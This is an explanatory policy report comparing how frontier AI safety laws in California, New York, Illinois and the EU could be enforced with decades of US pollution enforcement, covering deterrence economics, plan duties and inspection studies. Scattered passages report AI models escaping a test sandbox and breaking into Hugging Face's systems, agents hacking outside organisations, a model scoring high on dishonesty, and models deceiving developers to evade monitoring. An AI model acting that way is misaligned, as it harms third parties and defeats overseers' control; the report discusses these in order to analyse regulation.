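# Enforcing AI safety rules: the evidence from pollution control

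## AI safety rules, pollution rules and the idea of deterrence

Frontier AI safety laws govern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union adopted the first such rules in 2024, as a chapter of its AI Act. California followed in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. All four laws require developers to assess the severe risks of their models, document how they limit those risks, and report serious incidents to a public authority.

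Whether such a law makes anyone safer depends on compliance, which means doing what the rule requires, not just reporting that one does. There is almost no evidence on this yet. California's law took effect in January 2026, the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws start in January 2027. Pollution control has a far longer record. US regulators have inspected, warned and fined factories since the early 1970s. Over the same decades, factories have filed regular measurements of their discharges, so economists can compare what regulators did with what firms did next.

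### Four AI laws

California's SB 53 is the template for the other two American laws. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law from an online archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, its plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading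 the control of its developer or user.

The framework must address ten subjects, including the capability thresholds that signal danger, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a model), and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer chooses what to promise on each subject. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the approach "very light-touch" in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), and noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards. But once the framework is public, breaking it violates the law.

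Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a regular summary, by default every three months, of any assessment of risks from internal use. They may not make materially false statements about their compliance. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours. The term covers four kinds of event:

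- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI.

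New York's legislators first passed the RAISE Act with heavier fines and a different test for which developers count as large, then rewrote it in 2026 to resemble California's law. The rewrite cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a first violation now costs at most $1 million and any later one at most $3 million. Before California's bill passed, its maximum penalty had also fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and it had lost a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The rewritten New York text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It also creates an office to receive them within the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office may write rules that add reporting requirements,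 and it recovers its costs from the large developers.

Illinois restored the audit requirement, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out as the step beyond the California and New York laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), each large developer must hire an independent body every year to examine whether it has followed the rules on frameworks and disclosure. This is a third-party audit because the auditor is neither the developer nor the regulator. The auditor sees unredacted material, while the state and the public get a redacted copy of the report. Some duties start on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

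The European rules cover more companies. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Most of the large companies have signed a Code of Practice that explains these duties in detail. Under the code, they write safety frameworks and give them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules.

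An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It widened the AI Office's responsibility for products built on a provider's own models, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains. The draft under negotiation in May did not directly affect the Office's powers over the models themselves, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

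| Law | Main duties | Enforcer | Investigative powers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; report incidents in 15 days | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | None specific to the act | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As California, but incidents in 72 hours; disclosure statement | Attorney General; office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and writes rules | None specific to the act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
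| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | As New York, plus a yearly third-party audit | Attorney General; state emergency management agency receives reports | None specific to the act; access to the redacted audit report | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (enforceable since August 2026) | Documentation; for systemic-risk models also testing, risk reduction and incident reports | European Commission, through its AI Office | Demand documents; evaluate models, with access up to source code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

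The laws differ most in what the enforcer can find out for itself. The European Commission can demand documents, have its own staff or outside experts evaluate a model, and in the extreme case order a provider to withdraw the model from the market. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* quotes a Sidley Austin lawyer who notes that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation can be fined on its own. The American acts give enforcers no comparable power to enter a developer's offices, go through its records or test its models. An attorney general may have general powers of investigation under other state law, but has to suspect something before using them.

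Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. In their account, companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions and equips public bodies to check their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the checking is missing, because enforcement would have to rest on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the California act supports the critics. State agencies receive and review reports, but the act gives them no means of testing whether a report is true. Ziosi and colleagues, too, want California to strengthen the system for evaluating and assessing models.

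In California, New York and Illinois, only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only large developers are liable for it. Under California's rule, given in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits. California's act does not, and it lets employees sue over retaliation. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) adds that the Attorney General has hundreds of other priorities, and that a $1 million fine may be trivial beside these companies' revenues.

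### How pollution control works in the United States

The Clean Water Act of 1972 forbids factories and sewage works from discharging pollutants from a pipe into a river without a permit. The permit lasts up to five years and sets numerical limits. A typical sewage works may release no more than 30 milligrams of suspended solids per litre of water, averaged over a month. The federal Environmental Protection Agency oversees the system, and in nearly all states a state agency issues the permits and does most of the enforcement.

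Plants do most of the measuring themselves. The permit holder samples its discharge on a fixed schedule and sends the readings to the regulator, usually every month. This is self-reporting, in which a firm discloses its own performance, violations or incidents to the regulator. If a reading is over the limit, the plant's report is evidence against it, so the regulator can prove the violation without an investigation. Plants may be tempted to alter readings, so the Act makes knowing falsification a crime that carries up to two years in prison.

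Regulators check the paperwork by sending their own staff to inspect plants. Under the Clean Water Act, inspectors may enter the premises, copy records, examine the monitoring equipment and take their own samples. Some inspections are an hour's review of the files, while others last days and end with a laboratory analysis that the regulator can compare with the plant's figures for the same water.

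A regulator that finds a violation usually starts with a telephone call or a warning letter, and most minor cases end there. If the problem persists, the agency sends a formal notice and then an order to fix the problem by a certain date. The next step is a fine. The agency can impose modest fines itself but has to go to court for large ones. Prosecutors handle the worst cases. Local residents may also sue a polluter under the Act when the government has not done so, and they can use the plants' monthly readings, which are public, as evidence. Air pollution permits follow a similar pattern, though large power stations have instruments that record certain emissions continuously.

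The state AI laws require self-reporting, as this arrangement does. They set no numerical limit, since each developer writes its own framework, and they do not provide for inspectors to visit. Europe has provided for something like these inspectors, although Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models as small. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that called for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

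### When compliance pays

The standard economic account of why firms obey rules goes back to Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago who won the Nobel prize in 1992. His article *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treated an offence as a gamble. The offender gets an income Y from the offence and, with probability p, a punishment equivalent to losing f. The expected utility of offending is then

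p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U is the value the offender attaches to money. A person offends if this is more than the utility of spending the same effort elsewhere.

For a firm that counts only costs, and counts every dollar the same, the formula becomes much simpler. Let G be the gain from violating a rule, usually the money saved by not complying. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that the regulator finds and proves the violation. Let F be the fine, and R everything else the firm loses if caught, such as customers, legal fees or the cost of emergency repairs. Violating is worth G − p × (F + R) on average, and complying is worth zero by comparison. So the firm complies if

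p × (F + R) ≥ G.

The left-hand side is the expected penalty.

Suppose a metal-plating factory can save $200,000 a year by switching off its water treatment at night. The state inspects it once every two years on average. An inspector has a 50% chance of noticing the discharge, and the agency can prove 40% of the cases it notices. The detection probability for a year of violation is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. If caught, the factory pays a $500,000 fine and loses another $300,000 in legal costs and cancelled orders. The expected penalty is 0.1 × $800,000 = $80,000, well below the $200,000 it saves, so the factory switches off the treatment even though being caught would cost four times its annual savings.

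To change that answer through inspections alone, the state would have to raise the detection probability, p, to 0.25, which it could do by inspecting every year and proving half the cases it notices. To change it through the fine alone, the state would have to raise F from $500,000 to $1.7 million. Doubling p raises the expected penalty to $160,000, while doubling F raises it only to $130,000, because a higher p also makes the other losses, R, more likely. The larger R is, the greater the advantage of detecting more violations over raising the fine.

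Becker noticed that, because inspectors cost money and fines cost the state very little, a government could cut inspections and raise fines while keeping the expected penalty the same. Later economists found limits to this approach. A firm cannot pay more than it owns, courts resist imposing ruinous fines for small breaches, and a firm that faces the maximum fine for any violation has no reason to stop at a minor one. The American AI statutes cap fines explicitly, at $1 million for a first violation. A developer that counted only costs and had nothing else to lose would commit any single violation worth more than that, even if detection were certain. Deterrence would then depend almost entirely on R, or on how many violations a court was willing to count.

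### What the condition leaves out

Few firms behave exactly like the factory in the example. Many managers obey rules because they think they should, or because they live downstream and their neighbours know where they work. Such norms can produce good compliance even where the expected penalty is tiny, but they can weaken if managers see competitors break the rules and prosper.

The people who make a firm's decisions also have interests that differ from the firm's. A plant manager whose bonus depends on output may violate a rule even when the company would lose by it, and a manager who fears dismissal or prosecution may comply even when the company would gain by violating. For the manager who fears these penalties, the relevant F is the loss of a career or a prison sentence, and the company's fine matters little.

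Firms also exceed limits by mistake, as when a pump fails or an operator misreads a permit. The condition still partly applies, because a firm chooses how much to spend on maintenance and training, and a higher expected penalty makes that spending more worthwhile. But a bigger fine won't lead a firm to fix a violation it doesn't know about, while an inspector who points out the fault may solve the problem quickly.

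Finally, deterrence depends on the manager's own estimate of p, the probability of being caught. Regulators do not publish this probability and may not know it. Firms guess, and revise their guesses as they see what happens to themselves and to others.

### Specific and general deterrence

Specific deterrence is the effect of an inspection or sanction on the firm that received it. After a visit, the plating factory may conclude that inspectors come more often than it thought, or it may just fix what the inspector found. Inspections and sanctions can also weaken deterrence. A factory that gets a warning letter and hears nothing more has learned that violations bring little punishment, and one that has just been inspected may assume that it won't be inspected again for two years.

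General deterrence is the effect of an enforcement action on other firms that learn of it. When a state fines one paper mill, managers of other mills under the same agency may revise their own estimates of p without meeting an inspector. This is the more valuable effect for a regulator with few staff, since one case can influence many firms. But the other firms must hear about the case and think it could have happened to them. The state AI laws do little to help firms hear about cases. The agencies' annual incident reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so a developer would learn of a rival's trouble from a lawsuit, the press or industry gossip.

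A study that compares inspected plants with uninspected ones measures specific deterrence. If the uninspected plants have also cleaned up because they heard about the inspections, the comparison will make enforcement look less effective than it is.

### Measuring what enforcement does

Inspected plants usually pollute more than uninspected ones because inspectors go where they expect violations, so comparing the two groups can make inspections look harmful even when they work. Suppose 20 of 100 factories are badly run and break their limits in half of all months, while the other 80 break them in 5% of months. Inspectors know roughly which are which, and they visit 15 of the bad factories and 5 of the good ones. If the visits had no effect, the inspected group would be in violation about 39% of the time and the uninspected group about 8%. If the visits halved violations, the inspected group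 would still be in violation about 19% of the time, more than twice the rate of the others.

One way around this problem is to use lagged data. Researchers relate a plant's discharge in one quarter to whether it was inspected in an earlier quarter, since this quarter's pollution cannot have caused last quarter's inspection. This rules out reverse causation in the narrow sense, but the plant's own history can still bias the results. An inspection can look useless if the broken pump that prompted it is still broken a quarter later, or effective if it followed a random spike in pollution that would have subsided anyway. Researchers therefore also control for the plant's earlier discharges and compare each plant with itself over time. To study general deterrence, they often look at sanctions against other plants under the same regulator, which a plant's own pollution does little to cause. How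 far to trust the results depends on whether these adjustments capture everything the inspectors knew, including a good deal that is never entered in a database.

Random assignment solves this problem. The regulator draws lots to decide which plants get extra inspections, so the two groups are alike on average, even in ways only the inspectors know about. Any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, is the effect of the inspections. But the regulator has to agree to send staff to plants it has no reason to suspect. The experiment also needs many plants, which makes it a poor fit for frontier AI, where the rules cover only a few companies. General deterrence can also improve compliance in the comparison group and shrink the measured effect.

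Neither method helps if the pollution data is unreliable, and plants report much of that data themselves. An inspection can lead a plant to report more honestly as well as to pollute less. If a factory that used to understate its pollution starts reporting it accurately after an inspection, recorded pollution can rise even though real pollution stays the same or falls. The strongest evidence comes from studies in which someone other than the plant measured the pollution.

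## What counts as a violation

An enforcer can punish a firm only after proving that the firm broke a rule, and violations are much easier to prove for some rules than for others. If nobody can prove a violation, the expected penalty is close to zero, however many inspectors the state employs.

### Four kinds of duty

Pollution and AI rules impose four kinds of duty, which differ in what the enforcer must prove.

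- A limit duty caps something measurable, such as the suspended solids in a sewage works' discharge. The enforcer must prove that a reading was over the limit and that the measurement was sound.
- An equipment duty obliges a firm to install a given technology, such as a filter on a chimney. The enforcer must prove that the equipment is missing or switched off.
- A plan duty obliges a firm to write its own plan for controlling a risk and to follow it. The enforcer must prove what the firm promised, that the situation covered by the promise arose, and that the firm did not do what it had promised.
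- A disclosure duty obliges a firm to publish or report information. A missing document is easy to prove. To prove that a document is false, the enforcer has to learn the truth from somewhere else.

In a 2003 article, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called rules built on plan duties "management-based regulation". They argued that such rules suit industries where firms differ widely and the regulator cannot easily measure the result it wants. Reed, Austria and colleagues found this approach in all four regimes they examined in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), including data protection and British financial services. Each regime mainly requires firms to identify their own risks, install safeguards, watch for failures and correct them. They warn that the approach assumes firms can foresee what might go wrong, which is harder when an AI system chooses its own way of reaching a goal.

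Most of the main duties in the four AI laws are plan or disclosure duties.

| Duty | Law | Kind | What the enforcer must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | Disclosure | The framework is missing or omits a required subject |
| Follow the framework | California, New York, Illinois | Plan | The promise, the situation that triggered it, and the failure to act |
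| Publish a summary of risk assessments with each new model | California, New York, Illinois | Disclosure | The summary is missing or false |
| Report serious incidents | All four | Disclosure | The event happened, met the legal definition, and was known to the developer |
| Make no materially false statement about compliance | California | Disclosure | The statement was false and the error mattered |
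| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois | Closest to equipment | No qualified auditor did the work |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | EU | Mostly plan | The developer broke its own framework, or its measures were inadequate |
| Keep technical documentation and publish a training-data summary | EU | Disclosure | The document is missing or wrong |

None of these is a limit duty. The computing thresholds in the laws determine which developers the laws cover and do not cap how dangerous a model may be.

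Legislators could hardly have written a limit duty, because there is no agreement on what to measure. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's proposals for regulation, points out that those proposals rely on evaluation methods and measures of loss of control that do not yet exist.

### Does the design of a rule decide whether firms comply?

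Cynthia Giles, who ran the enforcement office of the US Environmental Protection Agency from 2009 to 2017, thinks that how often firms break environmental rules depends mostly on how the rules are written. In *Next Generation Compliance* (2022), she disputes the common belief that most firms comply and that enforcement takes care of the rest. She reports that under many federal rules, a quarter or more of the regulated facilities commit serious violations. Some rules make violations easy to commit and hard to prove, she argues, while others make compliance the easiest course.

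Giles's leading example of good design is the acid rain programme, which Congress created in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations. The government issues a fixed number of allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, and power stations can trade them. Instruments in the chimneys measure emissions continuously, and the power stations send the readings to the agency electronically. If an instrument fails, the power station must fill the gap with an estimate, and the rules raise that estimate if the instrument is often out of order, so a broken monitor costs the power station money. At the end of the year, the power station hands over one allowance for each ton it emitted. If it falls short, it must make up the missing allowances the next year and pay a fixed penalty, which the 1990 law set at $2,000 a ton and tied to inflation. No official has to decide whether to prosecute.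 Giles puts compliance at more than 99%.

In the late 1990s an allowance usually cost less than $200. A plant that emitted a ton without one saved at most $200 and risked $2,000, so a detection probability of 10% would have been enough to make compliance the less expensive choice. The monitors raised that probability to nearly 100%. The programme was enforced through detection and punishment built into the rule, so neither depended on an inspector's visit or a prosecutor's priorities.

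Giles contrasts this with New Source Review, a programme that applied to many of the same power stations. Older plants did not have to install modern pollution controls until they carried out a "major modification" that raised their emissions. Routine maintenance did not count, and each company judged for itself whether its work was routine. From the late 1990s the agency reviewed years of construction records and concluded that many companies had rebuilt their plants without installing the controls. The lawsuits that followed took years, largely because the two sides disagreed about what counted as routine.

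Comparing two programmes is weaker evidence than an experiment. Sulphur dioxide comes from a modest number of large chimneys, and cheap low-sulphur coal made the acid rain targets easier to meet than many people had expected, so Giles gives design some credit that belongs to those circumstances. But the contrast with New Source Review is still hard to explain without design, since both programmes regulated the same industry. AI plan duties resemble New Source Review more than the acid rain programme, because the company decides whether its obligations have been triggered.

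### What planning laws did to factories

Direct evidence on rules that require plans also comes from 14 US states. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, these states made factories that used toxic chemicals review their processes and write plans to use or release less of them. Some of the states, including Massachusetts and New Jersey, did not require factories to carry out their plans.

Lori Bennear, an environmental economist at Duke University, measured the effect of planning laws in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Using records on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, she compared changes in toxic releases in states that adopted a planning law with changes elsewhere. This removes fixed differences between states and trends that affected the whole country. Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by about 30% more than the others, and were more likely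 to report changing their processes to create less waste. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law, and Bennear found no significant difference after that.

One plausible reason the effect faded is that managers found savings in the first review that they had overlooked, and had less to find in later ones. Paperwork can also become routine. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the data came from the plants' own reports to a federal database, and a plant did not have to report a chemical if it used less than a set quantity. In a 2008 article on Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that plants dropping below this threshold could account for as much as 40% of the apparent fall in the state's releases.

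Bennear's result suggests that making a firm write a plan can change what it does, even if nobody can punish it for ignoring the plan. Frontier developers may benefit less. The major American ones promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write and follow safety frameworks, so they had probably made the easy discoveries that come from planning before California's law took effect.

The AI laws are also stricter, which could backfire by discouraging ambitious plans. A developer in California can be fined for falling short of its plan, whereas a factory in Massachusetts could write an ambitious one at no legal risk.

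### Two complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by not following the company's own rules.

The February 2026 complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models by their dangerous capabilities, and this was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards against such models going rogue, for example by deceiving their developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

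OpenAI's own documents gave the complaint some support. The company announced in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards". The detailed version, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, mostly describes defences against customers who might misuse the model. On the risk that the model might act against the company, OpenAI wrote that it monitored internal use only after the fact. It conceded that this fell short of what a formal Safeguards Report, the document in which it justifies its precautions, would need.

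OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It read the extra safeguards as applying only to models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. But OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute benchmarks and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and that the company should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The two sides largely agreed about what OpenAI had done but disagreed about what it had promised and whether the promise had been triggered. Those questions make a plan duty hard to enforce.

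The September complaint was about a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May and identifies as its official framework under California law. In it, the company describes tiers one to three for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then published no tiers for GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, contains no assessment of loss of control.

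OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations. That does not settle whether OpenAI followed the document it had chosen as its legal framework, and the text of that document can support either side. OpenAI wrote that it uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that most of its loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory", but also that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a risk. If OpenAI assigned tiers privately and left them out of its reports, it may have followed the document and still owe the public a better summary. If it assigned none, its compliance depends on whether "where appropriate and practicable" covers three major releases in a row.

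A duty to publish can be simpler to check, because an outsider can look for the document. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the Midas Project also argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the law's publication requirements when it released its Grok 4.5 model.

The office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the February complaint. Bonta acted publicly only after OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) shows that he demanded information from OpenAI on 29 September as part of a formal investigation. He sued the company on 16 November.

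The title page of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, but not SB 53. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. The older laws let him challenge the conduct itself without first proving what a particular sentence in a framework meant. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

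### Who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold

In both complaints, OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. In its Frontier Governance Framework it describes the final decision as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An attorney general who disagreed would have to persuade a court that the judgement was dishonest, or so unreasonable that it broke the promise, and test scores alone would rarely prove that.

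The developer also has a strong interest in the answer. Holden Karnofsky helped design the Responsible Scaling Policy, the AI company Anthropic's voluntary framework. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the Midas Project's newsletter, quotes him as saying the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have meant slowing down while competitors kept going. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

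The same article describes a dispute at Google over what counts as a new model. Google had promised to run new evaluations on any update that materially improved performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model, but Google's statements do not confirm this.

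The acid rain programme offers one way to limit this discretion, because it counts a missing measurement against the plant. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it treated missing evidence this way for one risk but not for another. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached its High threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as High anyway. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but there it concluded that the model lacked the ability and the extra safeguards did not apply. A law could require any developer that cannot rule out crossing a threshold to act as if it had crossed it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions that the company has done this in some cases, but only as an example of past practice. The drawback of such a law would be false alarms, since a developer would sometimes have to delay a harmless model because nobody had invented a good enough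 test.

### Models that escape before release

It is also unclear whether the law applies to a model that its developer is still testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that the inquiry has raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test.

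The case against coverage rests on Article 2 of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development on AI models before the provider places them on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. On this reading, an escape during internal testing breaks no duty under the Act, however much damage it does.

The case for coverage starts from Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the models' development, sale or use. The word "development" would add little if the duty began only at release. Article 2's exemption also excludes "testing in real-world conditions", and a test that ends on another company's servers has reached the real world. This second argument is weaker, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and these companies meant to keep their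 tests contained.

The answer may differ between models in the same incident. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models behind the Hugging Face breach included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. A preview of GPT-5.6 had come out in June, so OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for that model than for the unreleased one.

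California's law has a comparable gap, since its incident reporting rules do not cover the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. In August, OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thinks such duties may be necessary but would also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that cannot afford them. Better inspection would not close either gap, because inspectors could watch a model escape and still have no violation to report.

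### Do plan duties reward vague plans?

Because each developer writes the rules that bind it, critics argue that the law rewards writing as little as possible. A specific promise gives the state something to sue over and brings the developer no legal advantage. Suppose that keeping a promise would cost a developer $400,000 and the fine for breaking it is $1 million. If the promise is precise and the state could prove a breach half the time, the expected penalty is $500,000, so the developer keeps the promise. If the promise is vague and the state could prove a breach only 5% of the time, the expected penalty is $50,000, so the developer breaks it and saves an expected $350,000. A developer that considers only costs will therefore write the vague promise.

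Gallagher gives evidence that companies behave this way. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, although it already had the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. The legal framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding precautions to them. OpenAI also wrote a separate legal framework, though with detailed tiers. Gallagher concludes that self-written rules will drift towards the weakest ones. She writes for the organisation that filed the complaints, but the separate legal documents exist however she interprets them.

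xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did make a precise promise. In August 2025, before any of the state laws took effect, it pledged not to release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. This was in effect a self-imposed limit duty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the threshold did not apply to coding models, but anyone could see that the score was above it. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking model scored 49%, just under the limit.

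But the law cannot be the only cause of weak promises. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, had pointed to competitors who were "blazing ahead". Competition weakens promises that no court enforces, but precise public commitments can still help a company recruit staff and win customers.

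Defenders of plan duties reply that legislators can set minimum contents and give an agency the power to add to them. California did some of this. The State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft describes amendments that required developers to include capability thresholds in their frameworks, although a developer can still set the thresholds wherever it likes.

The American laws give regulators little power to tighten the rules later. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a yearly review in California, but the review covers the definitions that decide which models and companies fall under the law. New York's new office can add reporting requirements. European regulators have more options. If the AI Office finds the Code of Practice inadequate, the Commission can replace it with binding common rules. Providers must also reduce systemic risk whatever their own frameworks say, so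 a provider that fully followed a weak framework could still be in breach.

Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Gallagher cites as a critic of stricter rules, sees the lack of detail in SB 53 as a strength because the technology changes too fast for officials to write good technical standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write them, but does not think the companies should either. She points to accounting, where an expert non-profit board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. She also points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods.

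Massachusetts tried a more modest version with its factories. A state-certified planner had to sign off on each plant's plan, but the state did not tell plants which chemicals to cut or by how much. California's act gives no agency or outside expert the power to reject a framework because its promises are too weak.

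## How often regulators inspect, and whom

Even a rule with no loopholes deters nobody unless someone checks whether firms follow it. In pollution control, inspectors do most of the checking, and since 1990 economists have published estimates of how much a plant's pollution falls after an inspection. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) summarized the early work on steel mills, paper mills and factory safety and concluded that enforcement generally has some effect. The size of the effect depends on which plants inspectors choose and what happens to those caught breaking the rules.

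### Paper mills

Paper mills discharge a lot of organic waste, which uses up the oxygen in a river as microbes break it down. This effect is measured as biological oxygen demand, or BOD. In a 1990 article, Wesley Magat and Kip Viscusi studied the BOD that 77 American mills reported in the early 1980s. They related each quarter's discharge only to inspections in earlier quarters, and found that each inspection cut average reported discharge by about 20% and that the reduction lasted. On average, a mill was inspected roughly every two years.

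The federal database listed 194 sources of BOD, but only 77 had sent in their reports. The mills that did not report might have responded differently to inspections than those that did.

Laplante and Rilstone (1996), in *Environmental Inspections and Emissions of the Pulp and Paper Industry in Quebec*, used monthly reports from 46 of the province's 59 mills for 1985 to 1990 and a record of all 54 inspections in which environment ministry staff took water samples. The average mill could expect such a visit about once every six years. They first related each month's discharge to inspections over the previous twelve months, allowing for the mill's size, region, product and discharge a year earlier. By this method, each past inspection cut biochemical oxygen demand (BOD) by about 7%.

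They then tried to account for the threat of a visit as well. Ministry staff had said they wanted to visit as many mills as possible, so a mill with several past inspections was less likely to get another, while large mills were more likely to get one. The researchers used these patterns to estimate each mill's chance of a visit in each month, and used that estimate in place of the actual visit. Past inspections now appeared to cut BOD by about 28%.

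The second method works only if the number of past visits affects pollution solely by changing the chance of another visit. But Laplante and Rilstone also found that visits themselves had lasting effects on pollution, which makes that assumption doubtful. Their results are good evidence that inspections reduced pollution, but much weaker evidence of the size of the reduction.

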